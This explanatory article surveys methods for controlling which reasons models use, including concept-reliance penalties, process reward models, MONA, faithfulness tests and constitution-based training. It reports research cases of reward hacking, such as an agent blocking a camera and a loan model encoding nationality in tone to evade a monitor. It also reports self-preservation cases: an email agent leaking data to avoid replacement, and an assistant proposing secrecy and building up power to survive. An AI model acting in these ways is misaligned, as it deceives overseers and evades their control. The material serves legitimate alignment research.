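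ω(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ(zₜ) ].

Here zₜ is the score for the unwanted concept at token t, ρ turns it into a penalty of zero or more, and γ, which is at most 1, gives later tokens less weight. E is the average over prompts and answers. If three successive tokens have penalties of 0, 2 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the total is 0 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 2.61. In reinforcement learning, developers subtract λ times this total from the reward. The score can come from the model's own activations, from a frozen copy of the model or from a separate model that reads the text. Fel and colleagues used expression penalties against reward hacking and harmful answers, and reliance penalties against sycophancy and image shortcuts.

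Reliance depends on what happens between the concept and the output. To measure it, split the network at one layer. The first part turns the input into activations, z, and the second part, the readout, turns them into a score, s(z), such as the score for "collapsed". Let v be the concept direction, with length 1. The two simplest measures of reliance are:

- Gradient: ν = ∇s(z) · v
- Gradient times input: ν = (∇s(z) · v)(z · v)

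The gradient measure is the slope of the score along the concept direction. Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the amount of the concept present to estimate how much the concept contributes to this score. The penalty, ω, is the average of ν² over the training examples.

A linear readout, s(z) = w · z + b, has the same slope everywhere. The gradient measure is w · v, and gradient times input is (w · v)(z · v). Increasing the amount of the concept by δ moves the activations by δv and changes the score by δ(w · v), so the concept has no effect exactly when w · v = 0. If the amount of the concept varies between examples, each penalty is also zero exactly when w · v = 0.

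The overlapping directions from before show how this works. With the lung sign at (1, 0) and the drain at (0.6, 0.8), a treated collapse gives the activation (1.6, 0.8), and a healthy lung without a drain gives (0, 0). If b is 0, fitting the labels requires

1.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1.

Gradient descent from zero finds (0.5, 0.25), which scores both an untreated collapse and a healthy lung with a drain at 0.5. For the treated collapse, the gradient measure is 0.5 and gradient times input is 0.8. The reliance rule adds a second equation,

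0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0,

and only (1, −0.75) satisfies both. This model scores an untreated collapse at 1 and a healthy lung with a drain at 0. Its second weight isn't zero, because it has to cancel the part of the drain that overlaps with the lung sign.

Fel and colleagues prove the general version. If at least one of the models that best fit the task ignores the concept, then for any positive λ the penalty selects exactly the best-fitting models that ignore it. Such a model has the lowest possible task loss and no penalty, so any model with a higher task loss or a positive penalty has a higher total loss. The theorem assumes a linear readout, fixed activations and a correct direction. It doesn't cover cases where the concept carries real information that nothing else provides, because no best-fitting model then ignores it.

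The penalty has to use the slope of the score, not the slope of the loss. When a model fits the data perfectly, the squared loss is at its minimum for every example, so the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, even if the model relies only on the drain.

If a readout isn't linear, a slope can miss a sudden jump in the score, just as an input gradient can. Some of the other measures that Fel and colleagues tested compare the score before and after a larger change. One deletes the concept from the activations, and another replaces its amount with the amount from a different example. Both would detect a jump if the change crossed it.

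### Birds that always match their background

Fel and colleagues tested reliance penalties on Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They built a version with 2,066 training images in which landbirds appeared only on land and waterbirds only on water, so bird type and background were perfectly confounded. They then fine-tuned all the weights of DINOv2, an image network pretrained on unlabelled pictures.

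To find the background direction, they used 64 birds, each pasted onto both a land and a water background. They subtracted the activations for the land version from those for the water version and averaged the differences. This required no bird labels. They recalculated the direction every 100 training steps because the network could otherwise start to represent the background along a different direction.

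The test set contained 256 new birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, hardly better than guessing. With a reliance penalty at the last layer, it rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the measure. With the penalties at an earlier layer, it ranged from 85.9% to 93.8%. The team also generated images that strongly activated each network's output. These showed mostly water and branches for the ordinary network, and birds for the networks trained with penalties.

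This is strong evidence that a constraint on internal concepts can make up for labels that don't distinguish two reasons. The missing information comes from the 128 paired images, which aren't confounded because they show the same birds on both backgrounds. Anyone who knew which birds were waterbirds could have used these images as ordinary counterexamples. The advantage of the penalty is that it needs only the contrast in background, which developers can create without knowing the right answers.

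A reliance penalty is also not always more accurate than simpler methods. With DINOv2 frozen and only the readout trained, deleting the background direction gave similar accuracy. The main difference was that the background remained readable in the activations under the penalties but not after deletion.

### Rules that depend on context

A reliance rule can also apply only in some situations. Fel and colleagues multiply each penalty by a switch:

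ω(θ) = E[ Σₖ 1(cₖ > 0) · ν(z, vₖ)² ].

The term 1(cₖ > 0) equals 1 when context k is present and 0 otherwise, and vₖ is the direction of the concept that the model should ignore in that context. For example, a hospital could have a classifier ignore image borders only on films from portable scanners.

Their main demonstration uses photographs of English springer spaniels. The rule was to use the tongue if it was visible and the ears otherwise. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of DINOv3, a newer image network, and used its concepts both to detect when the tongue was visible and to specify what the readout should ignore. The penalty can only forbid reliance, so developers have to express a preference for the tongue by banning the alternatives whenever the tongue is visible. Maps of the regions that influenced the score showed that the original readout used much of the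 head, while the new one concentrated on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears when it wasn't.

Such maps are only indirect evidence, so the team also covered parts of the images and measured how far the score fell. The reported figures are for a similar rule about golf balls, which was to use the tee if there was one and otherwise the ball. In photographs with a tee, covering the tee lowered the score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. For a readout trained to use only the ball, covering the tee did not lower the score, and covering the ball lowered it by about 50%.

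The method works just as well for bad rules. The team made one readout recognise chainsaws mainly from the wood around them, and covering the wood lowered the readout's score by about 75%. In another test, a readout used a watermark to recognise golf balls whenever the image had one. These experiments show a good deal of control over which reason a readout uses on photographs of familiar objects, but developers still have to decide whether that reason is a good one.

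With masks or a concept bottleneck, a rule like the one about tongues would require someone to annotate every photograph. Here, the network's own concepts determine when the rule applies, but people or another model still have to work out what those concepts represent.

### The cost of working inside the model

The number of contrasting examples is usually small compared with the training set. It was 128 images for Waterbirds, and Zou and colleagues often needed fewer for a language model. But the examples should differ in the unwanted concept and in as little else as possible. That is easy to arrange for birds, which can be pasted onto new backgrounds, and harder for chest X-rays, because a hospital rarely has two of the same lung in the same condition, one with a drain and one without.

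Fel and colleagues had no such pairs for their chest X-ray experiment. They found the drain direction from labels, using 600 films balanced for disease and drain, so 150 showed an untreated collapse. A hospital could instead use these films as counterexamples, as with the paired bird images, though it might still prefer the penalty if it wanted to use the same direction for several tasks.

Developers also need access to the model's activations and, for every method except steering, the ability to train it. A company that uses a model through an online service normally has neither. Gradient routing is more demanding, because Cloud and colleagues trained their language models from scratch with the routing in place. Penalties on a gradient usually require a second backward pass, since training has to calculate how the gradient changes with the weights. The code takes only a few lines, but Nanda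 expects that changing the highly optimised training systems of the largest AI companies would be so difficult that only a large benefit would justify it. Other researchers think a simple version, which uses a probe's score as part of the reward, would take only a few days to add.

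## Supervising written reasoning steps

A language model also writes out its reasoning in words, which anyone who knows the subject can read without access to its activations. Suppose a model that reads chest films writes, "There is a drain on the left, so the lung has probably collapsed." If drains and collapsed lungs always appear together in the films, this conclusion is always right, so outcome supervision can only reinforce it. A radiologist can still mark the step as wrong. Labels on steps can therefore distinguish two reasons that always lead to the same answer, if the model writes down the reason it actually used.

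*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, makes the general case for supervising reasoning steps. People often trust a result because of the reasoning behind it rather than because they have seen similar results before. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. The same should hold for tasks where nobody can collect outcomes in time to train on them, such as predicting the effects of a vaccine or a policy decades ahead. A person can check today whether each step towards a 30-year forecast makes sense, even though they can't yet score the forecast itself.

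The essay's safety argument is that developers can only reward outcomes they can measure, so they reward whatever makes the measurement look good. As systems become more capable, tampering with a sensor or misleading an institution may become easier than doing the task. If developers instead judge each step by whether it is the right thing to do, there is no final measurement to game. This approach, which Stuhlmüller and Byun call "safety by construction", requires steps small enough that little unexamined computation happens inside each one. For a literature review, the steps might include asking whether a study was a randomised trial and whether its participants resemble the reader.

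Ought also acknowledges a pressure in the other direction, because developers can almost always improve a system's score on any one measure by training all its parts together for that score. The parts then lose their separate meanings. Sutton described this shift in computer vision and language processing.

### How a process reward model works

People can't read every step that a model writes during training, so they label a sample and train a second model to imitate their judgments. This is a process reward model. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built one for mathematics in three stages:

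1. A language model wrote solutions with one step per line.
2. People labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake.
3. A second language model learned to predict the label at the end of each step.

For a new solution, the process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct. The score of the whole solution is the product of these probabilities:

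S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose a solution has three steps, each with a 0.9 probability of being correct. Multiplying these gives a score of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A second solution has nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3, which gives about 0.27. Its average step is slightly higher (0.92 against 0.90), but its product is much lower because of the one bad step, which is enough to ruin an argument. The product also penalises length. Twenty steps at 0.98 score only 0.67, although each is more likely to be right than any step in the first solution. When Lightman and colleagues used the lowest step score instead of the product, the share of problems solved barely changed, from 78.2% to 77.6%.

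Developers can use the scores to pick the best of many solutions or as a reward in reinforcement learning.

Human labels are expensive, so many teams generate labels automatically. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a model completes the solution several times from a given step. If seven of ten attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 0.7. This is much cheaper, but it measures how often a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is a good reason. On perfectly confounded films, the step about the drain would score 1.0.

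### Similar answers, different reasoning

The first thorough comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), found that supervising steps hardly changed how often a model was right. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems. Some versions learned only from whether the final answer was correct, and others learned to imitate solutions written by people. At test time each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the team chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. People then checked the solutions that had reached the right answer for mistakes.

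| Training | How the team chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

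A developer who looked only at final answers would see little reason to pay for human-written solutions. The last column shows a much larger difference, but it is noisy because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both checkers saw it, and 31.7% if it counted when either did.

The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with the outcome labels. Recognising sound steps was apparently the easiest way to predict a right answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset, but the result does show that a model can learn good reasons from outcome labels when bad reasons rarely lead to the right answer.

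Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems and far more labels, about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model, built on GPT-4, selected one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the selected solution was correct for 78.2% of them. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions per problem, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

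These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. The large process model labelled the solutions in place of humans, and every small reward model learned from the same solutions. Process supervision did better at every dataset size, even when the outcome labels marked down solutions that had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues attribute this advantage to process labels showing where the first mistake is, which outcome labels don't. However, a later theorem by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie implies that the advantage need not be large when the data cover the task well.

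The team describes the result as a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. They showed that step labels produce a better reward model for judging solutions, but they never trained the model that wrote the solutions against it, so they did not show that such training gives a model better reasons. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* says that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond maths. Three years later, *PRO-Step* (2026) still describes research on process reward models as concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. Existing process reward models may also be out of date, since Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, found that they give unreliable scores to newer models trained to reason at length.

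### Checking every claim in chess

In some domains a program can check each reasoning step, so developers need neither human labellers nor a learned judge. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this verifiable process supervision and test it mainly on chess. They first trained two language models on 10,000 example analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis states what each candidate move captures, how play might continue and the player's chance of winning, then names the best move. Because every claim has a fixed place, a simple program can extract it and check it against Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

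Reinforcement learning then used the reward

R = R_format + R_move + λ Σₖ wₖrₖ,

where rₖ is a score from 0 to 1 for claims of type k, and the weights wₖ sum to 1. During training, the weights shift towards the types of claim that the model still gets wrong most often.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Average error in stated winning chance | Chosen move is the one rated highest in the text |
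|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Examples only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Examples, then moves rewarded | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Examples, then moves and claims rewarded | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Examples only | 21.5% | 35 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Examples, then moves rewarded | 54.1% | 73 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Examples, then moves and claims rewarded | 54.5% | 29 points | 98.5% |

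Rewarding only the moves more than doubled accuracy but badly damaged the analysis. The Llama model ended up contradicting its own stated winning chances in almost 70% of positions, so it can't have been choosing its moves based on those numbers. Rewarding the claims repaired the analysis without making the moves worse.

It didn't make them noticeably better either. The Llama model played about equally well whether its analysis was coherent or nonsense, so it may not have needed the analysis to choose a move. A model could pick the move first and then write winning chances to fit it. We would expect the high figures in the last column whether the text determined the move or the move determined the text.

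Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in grade-school maths with a much smaller model. Training on final answers alone gave 76.0% accuracy, but the answer matched the conclusion of the written reasoning only 62.1% of the time. With rewards for correct arithmetic and for agreement between reasoning and answer, accuracy was 76.3% and the answer matched the reasoning 88.9% of the time.

All of this depends on having something like Stockfish for each step. The tasks that most interested Ought, such as long-range forecasting, have no equivalent.

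### Judges with the wrong reasons

Where no program can check the steps, developers often ask a language model to judge them, but it can also judge for bad reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied judge models that compare two answers, list their reasons and choose the better answer. Experts had already compared the same answers and explained their choices. The team had a language model split each expert explanation into points and count how many of them the judge model had also listed.

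In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the second answer, partly because the first broke the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose the second answer. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them and instead praised the emoji and the labels saying "Under 100 Characters". Across the whole test, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons. The best of 19 models matched only about 40% of those reasons.

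Wang and colleagues then trained a judge with a reward that multiplies the score for the verdict by the score for the reasons, so a correct verdict with no matching reason gets no reward. The share of matched reasons rose from 25% to 37%, and the judge beat versions trained only on verdicts by 3 and 7 percentage points on two benchmarks. This is decent evidence that supervising reasons can improve the verdicts too. However, the score for reasons measures how well they match what the experts wrote, so a valid reason the experts left out gets no credit.

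*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that correct maths answers almost always came with valid reasoning, while correct choices between two answers often came with flawed critiques. A judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing, whereas flawed reasoning rarely leads to the right number in maths. Reasoning steps therefore need the most correction in tasks such as judging, where correct steps are hardest to define.

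### Rewarding steps for their foreseeable effects

Scoring steps doesn't by itself stop a model from learning to game the outcome. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward and the rewards that come after it, so a model can learn to take a step that looks harmless but leads to a reward later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a method that stops crediting actions with later rewards.

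In state s, ordinary training favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards,

while MONA favours the one that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here r is the immediate reward and A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be without seeing what it leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

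In one of the team's tests, an agent in a small grid world should push one block into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a block goes in. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can score twice. Each block adds 1 to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01 from the reward. If the intended route takes 5 moves and the route that blocks the camera takes 12, the totals are 0.95 and 1.88, so ordinary training teaches the agent to block the camera. If the overseer gives 0.2 for a move towards the hole and nothing for a move towards the camera, then under MONA the first move is worth 0.19 and the second −0.01, regardless of how much reward the second would have led to later.

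In another experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which poor programs could pass. When trained with MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones. In these comparisons, the two methods used identical rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

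The third test is the most relevant to forbidden reasons. A model had to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

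The model with ordinary training scored almost perfectly and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote that a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an English applicant's "extremely low margin needs careful consideration", although the figures were the same. When the researchers changed only the nationality, leaving even the correct decision the same, the model's performance fell sharply, so nationality was one of its reasons. The model trained with MONA stayed close to 70%, and changing the nationality made no difference. Its rewriting step received no reward from the later decision, so training could not reinforce the hidden signal.

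The approval must not depend on real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten text, the hidden signal came back. Step scores from automatic completions also depend on outcomes, so they would bring back the same incentive.

MONA does nothing to prevent a bad action that is rewarded immediately, such as flattering a user or writing a program that just returns the expected test results. It also doesn't guarantee that a model won't pursue a long-term plan for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking.

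Their grid world used an overseer with very good foresight. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that overseer with classifiers that had learned what to approve. The best version never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original. Heath's training runs were very short, so the agent may not have learned enough to block the camera or complete the task.

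### What approval may cost

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a system trained this way may not be able to do much. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, he accepts that the method stops training from reinforcing harmful real-world strategies. But he worries that the system learns only to propose the next step that an auditor will rate most highly, not to make its project succeed, so the auditor has to supply all the direction.

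He gives the example of an AI designing an aeroplane that proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. This might be the right question, but to know that, the auditor would need to understand the whole design so far and see why this question is better than thousands of others that look just as sensible. An audit that thorough could take as much work as redoing the project.

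The problem is worse for steps meant to find something out. If an AI asks to buy a technical standard because it is unsure about a laser safety limit, the auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure. The auditor can only reward questions that would seem useful to someone in the AI's position. Byrnes also expects the method to rule out good actions that people can't understand, such as move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. That move baffled experts until after the game.

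Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would probably never find that move, but they consider this acceptable when developers can't tell a brilliant strategy from a harmful one. They think the system can still be better than its overseer, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. The AI can explain its proposal, and the overseer can take as long as necessary, consult other models or commission research before approving it.

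In the discussion under Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post on *MONA*, one participant asked whether a computer-using agent would just learn to impress its judge. A member of the team replied that an overseer might approve a wrong click while booking a restaurant, but would then see the wrong page and approve going back. The result might be "a somewhat inefficient agent", but not a useless one. Another suggestion was to have two AIs debate which step is better before a human judge, who would mark down any leap that is hard to follow.

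The experiments don't settle this disagreement. The language-model tasks had two steps each, and Byrnes's objection concerns projects with so much history that no auditor can keep up. The negative tax Lightman and colleagues report doesn't refute him either, since he expects the tax to be small or even negative for today's systems and to grow as systems get better at working things out for themselves. He also says he may have overlooked good counterarguments. The size of a step probably matters most. Small steps are easy to judge but need constant approval, while large ones leave more room for reasoning that nobody sees.

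### Does the written step cause the answer?

Byrnes has a more basic objection to every method that grades written steps. Developers plan to approve a model's written steps and hope that nothing else important is going on, but Byrnes wants "a plan, not a hope". If the written steps don't produce the answer, approving them constrains what the model writes but not its reasons for the answer.

Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects what caused the model's answer. It can be unfaithful because it played no part in producing the answer, or because it leaves out something that did. Researchers test for the first failure by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. They test for the second by planting hints in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hints the model used.

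Suppose a model is adding 36 and 59 and writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering 95. A tester changes this to "carry 2" and lets the model continue. If it answers 105, the written step affected the answer. If it still answers 95, it may have worked out the sum without the text, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, so the tester has to read what it writes next. Testers can also cut the reasoning short to see whether the model already has its answer, or reword it to see whether the answer depended on the wording as well as the meaning. In the loan task, rewriting every summary in the same neutral tone should have removed the hidden signal.

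In a hint test, researchers add a cue such as "a professor thinks the answer is C" and look for cases where the cue changes the answer. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. In Young's test with misleading hints, a person grading the steps would have found something to object to in most of the wrong answers that matched the hint, but would have missed the hint's influence in at least one in nine. The loan experiment used nationality as the hint, and the model's text almost never mentioned it. That model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is now old and had been trained on a task where using the hidden reason earned high reward, so the result is better evidence of what training can produce than of what current models usually do.

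Maths models can also bypass their written reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2026) examines solutions that jump to the right answer without a valid argument. Its experiments suggest that the models were often recalling the answer, in some cases from their original training data. Rewarding whole solutions according to a marking scheme for each problem reduced these jumps by 71%. On a 2024 competition, the share of problems for which the model found a verified solution within 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

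A model could pass that marking scheme by recalling the answer and then writing a valid derivation. This hardly matters in maths, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. But in medicine, a model could diagnose a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it, then write a convincing description of the lung. A radiologist reading the steps would approve every one, yet the model would misdiagnose the next patient who has a drain and a healthy lung. Good results in maths and chess are therefore weak evidence that step supervision can control a model's reasons in fields where the written steps can't prove the conclusion.

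Developers can force the answer to depend on the text by hiding the original input from the step that gives the answer. The loan task did this, so the rewritten application was in effect a concept bottleneck made of words. It leaked in much the same way, because the words carried more information than their plain meaning. Although the text caused the decision, the decision still depended on nationality until the researchers stopped rewarding the rewriting step for what happened afterwards.

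## Stating permitted reasons as written principles

Step supervision requires a judgment about every step. Developers can instead write down once the principles a model should follow in its reasoning and train it to apply them, leaving it to work out the steps. For the chest films, one sentence might be enough: "Diagnose from the lung and never from signs of treatment." Unlike a mask over the drain, this sentence also covers a clip that nobody anticipated, provided the model recognises the clip as a sign of treatment.

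The best-known text of this kind is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation so well that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself", and to act well in cases those rules would miss. The three main ways to train a model on such a text differ in how much of it reaches the model.

### Feedback guided by a constitution

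Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces human ratings of harmful answers with ratings by a language model that applies written principles. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) divides the training into a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, used only the second, which works like this:

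1. A language model writes two answers to each question.
2. A feedback model reads the question, both answers and one principle drawn at random from the constitution. It gives the probability that each answer is the better one.
3. A preference model learns to score single answers in a way that agrees with those probabilities.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write answers that score highly.

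In the usual form of step 3, if the feedback model gives answer A a probability p of being better than answer B, the loss is

−p log σ(s_A − s_B) − (1 − p) log σ(s_B − s_A),

where s_A and s_B are the scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a gap between scores into a probability. The loss is lowest when the gap equals log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.8 therefore calls for a gap of about 1.4, and a probability of 0.5 for no gap.

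The principle is used only at step 2. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out that the assistant learns from the resulting labels and never from the principle's text. Constitutional AI is therefore a kind of outcome supervision in which the labels come from a principle, and it has the same weakness on perfectly confounded films. If the feedback model sees only final diagnoses, the rule about signs of treatment won't change how it ranks them.

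### Learning to recall the text

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed for the company's reasoning models, teaches the model the text as well:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant part of the safety specification in the prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. A reward model that can see the specification filters out poor responses.
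3. They remove the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what is left. To reproduce reasoning that refers to the policy, the model now has to remember the policy.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same reward model supplying part of the reward.

The fine-tuning trains the model to imitate whole passages of reasoning, although nobody marks individual steps. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take website payments that the police can't trace. The model, o1, decodes the request, cites the policy against helping people break the law, identifies the cipher as a trick, and refuses.

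OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro without refusing harmless requests more often. Those models differ from o1 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the specification. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* gives more direct support. Its experiments suggest that training a model only to refuse makes it rely on superficial shortcuts, while training it to reason from written guidelines helps it resist new kinds of attack.

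### Learning from documents about the text

Developers can also train a model on text about its specification before they show it any examples of good behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this with synthetic documents between general pretraining and fine-tuning.

Their simplest experiment used statements of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone could have these preferences because the cheeses they favor are affordable or because those cheeses are American. The team wrote one specification for each explanation and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data. After this, the copy trained on the affordability explanation preferred affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the American explanation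 took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The cheese data fit both values, much as the confounded films fit both the lung and the drain. The documents determined which value the model learned, as the penalty on w₂ determined which feature the model with two weights used. But The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together was not enough.

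Li and colleagues also tested a case closer to a real safety problem. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this through harmful actions such as leaking company data. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools or email.

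Training on documents and then on examples cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on examples with written reasoning, modelled on the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, cut the rates only to 48% and 14%. The advantage can disappear with enough examples. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero whether or not it was also trained on the documents.

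The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried similar training on Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. Fine-tuning on conversations improved the model's scores on all the safety tests, and fine-tuning on documents improved its scores on most of them. But the team spent many weeks on documents before seeing any benefit, and early attempts badly damaged the model's other abilities, so training on documents is less practical than Li and colleagues' results alone might suggest.

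### How general a principle should be

Developers who use ordinary language still have to choose how abstract it should be. Kundu and colleagues compared two extremes. Their specific constitution had four principles for each of five traits: a model's stated desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and an identity of its own, and its tendency to take risks. Their general constitution had nine versions of one idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

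The researchers trained two preference models on the same questions and the same pairs of answers, so that only the principles differed. A third model applied the general principles to 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits. They then tested whether each model scored harmless answers above risky ones on nine sets of about 1,000 questions.

The specific principles did slightly better on average, but the general ones nearly matched them on some traits. The general principles did worst on the desire for an identity, where they favoured the harmless answer almost 60% of the time; guessing would have scored 50%. What is best for humanity has no obvious bearing on whether an AI should claim an identity. The general principles also worked only in the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters, and not in one with 52 billion. On ordinary harmful answers, which neither constitution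 targeted, the model trained on the wider questions did better than one trained on human ratings.

Kundu and colleagues next trained assistants against these scores. An assistant trained on the general principles without human ratings of helpfulness became evasive after about 250 training steps. When the team added those ratings, crowdworkers judged the assistant about as helpful as one trained with ordinary constitutional AI and nearly as harmless. The team also asked both assistants how they would protect something essential to their survival. The ordinary constitutional AI assistant suggested keeping it secret and building up its own power. The one trained on general principles said it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive.

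These results mostly concern what the models say about themselves. The assistants trained on general principles answered "no" to nearly all of a broad set of yes-or-no questions about beliefs and desires, so they scored about 50%. Kundu and colleagues concluded that such questions are not very useful for evaluating these assistants.

A broad principle also leaves its interpretation to the model, which Kundu and colleagues call a potentially huge problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that the model will interpret "good for humanity" using its training data. It may therefore favour the perspectives best represented there, and developers may find this hard to detect before release. Kundu and colleagues also say they chose the wording of their principles somewhat arbitrarily, whereas *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical method to select 15 of Anthropic's 58 earlier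 principles for training.

Later work mostly favours more detail. The Decoder reports that concrete guidance did better than general principles in Li and colleagues' experiments. At Google DeepMind, a model given a short list of traits forced them into conversations where they didn't belong. Examples meant to teach it when to ask for clarification led it to ask even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The document that worked best explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them, although the team didn't test the effect of these explanations separately.

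### Rules or reasons

Developers can make written principles more detailed by adding rules or by explaining the rules they have. Anthropic and OpenAI have made somewhat different choices. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Claude's earlier constitution relied on explicit principles. The current one mostly describes considerations for Claude to weigh. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic explains those too, in the hope that Claude will agree with them. Anthropic wrote the document primarily for Claude.

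OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes hard rules that users and developers cannot override, defaults that they can, and lists of considerations for unclear cases. OpenAI argues for being explicit partly because a model rarely knows a user's full situation, so a rule can make its behaviour more predictable. It also argues that greater intelligence doesn't settle which values should take priority when they conflict, and that if the only instruction were "be helpful and safe", the public would have no written boundary to argue about. OpenAI also rejects something close to Kundu and colleagues' general principle. The company's own goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

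Some rules exist only because earlier models needed them. OpenAI once told its models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update removed guidance written for models that did not reason before answering.

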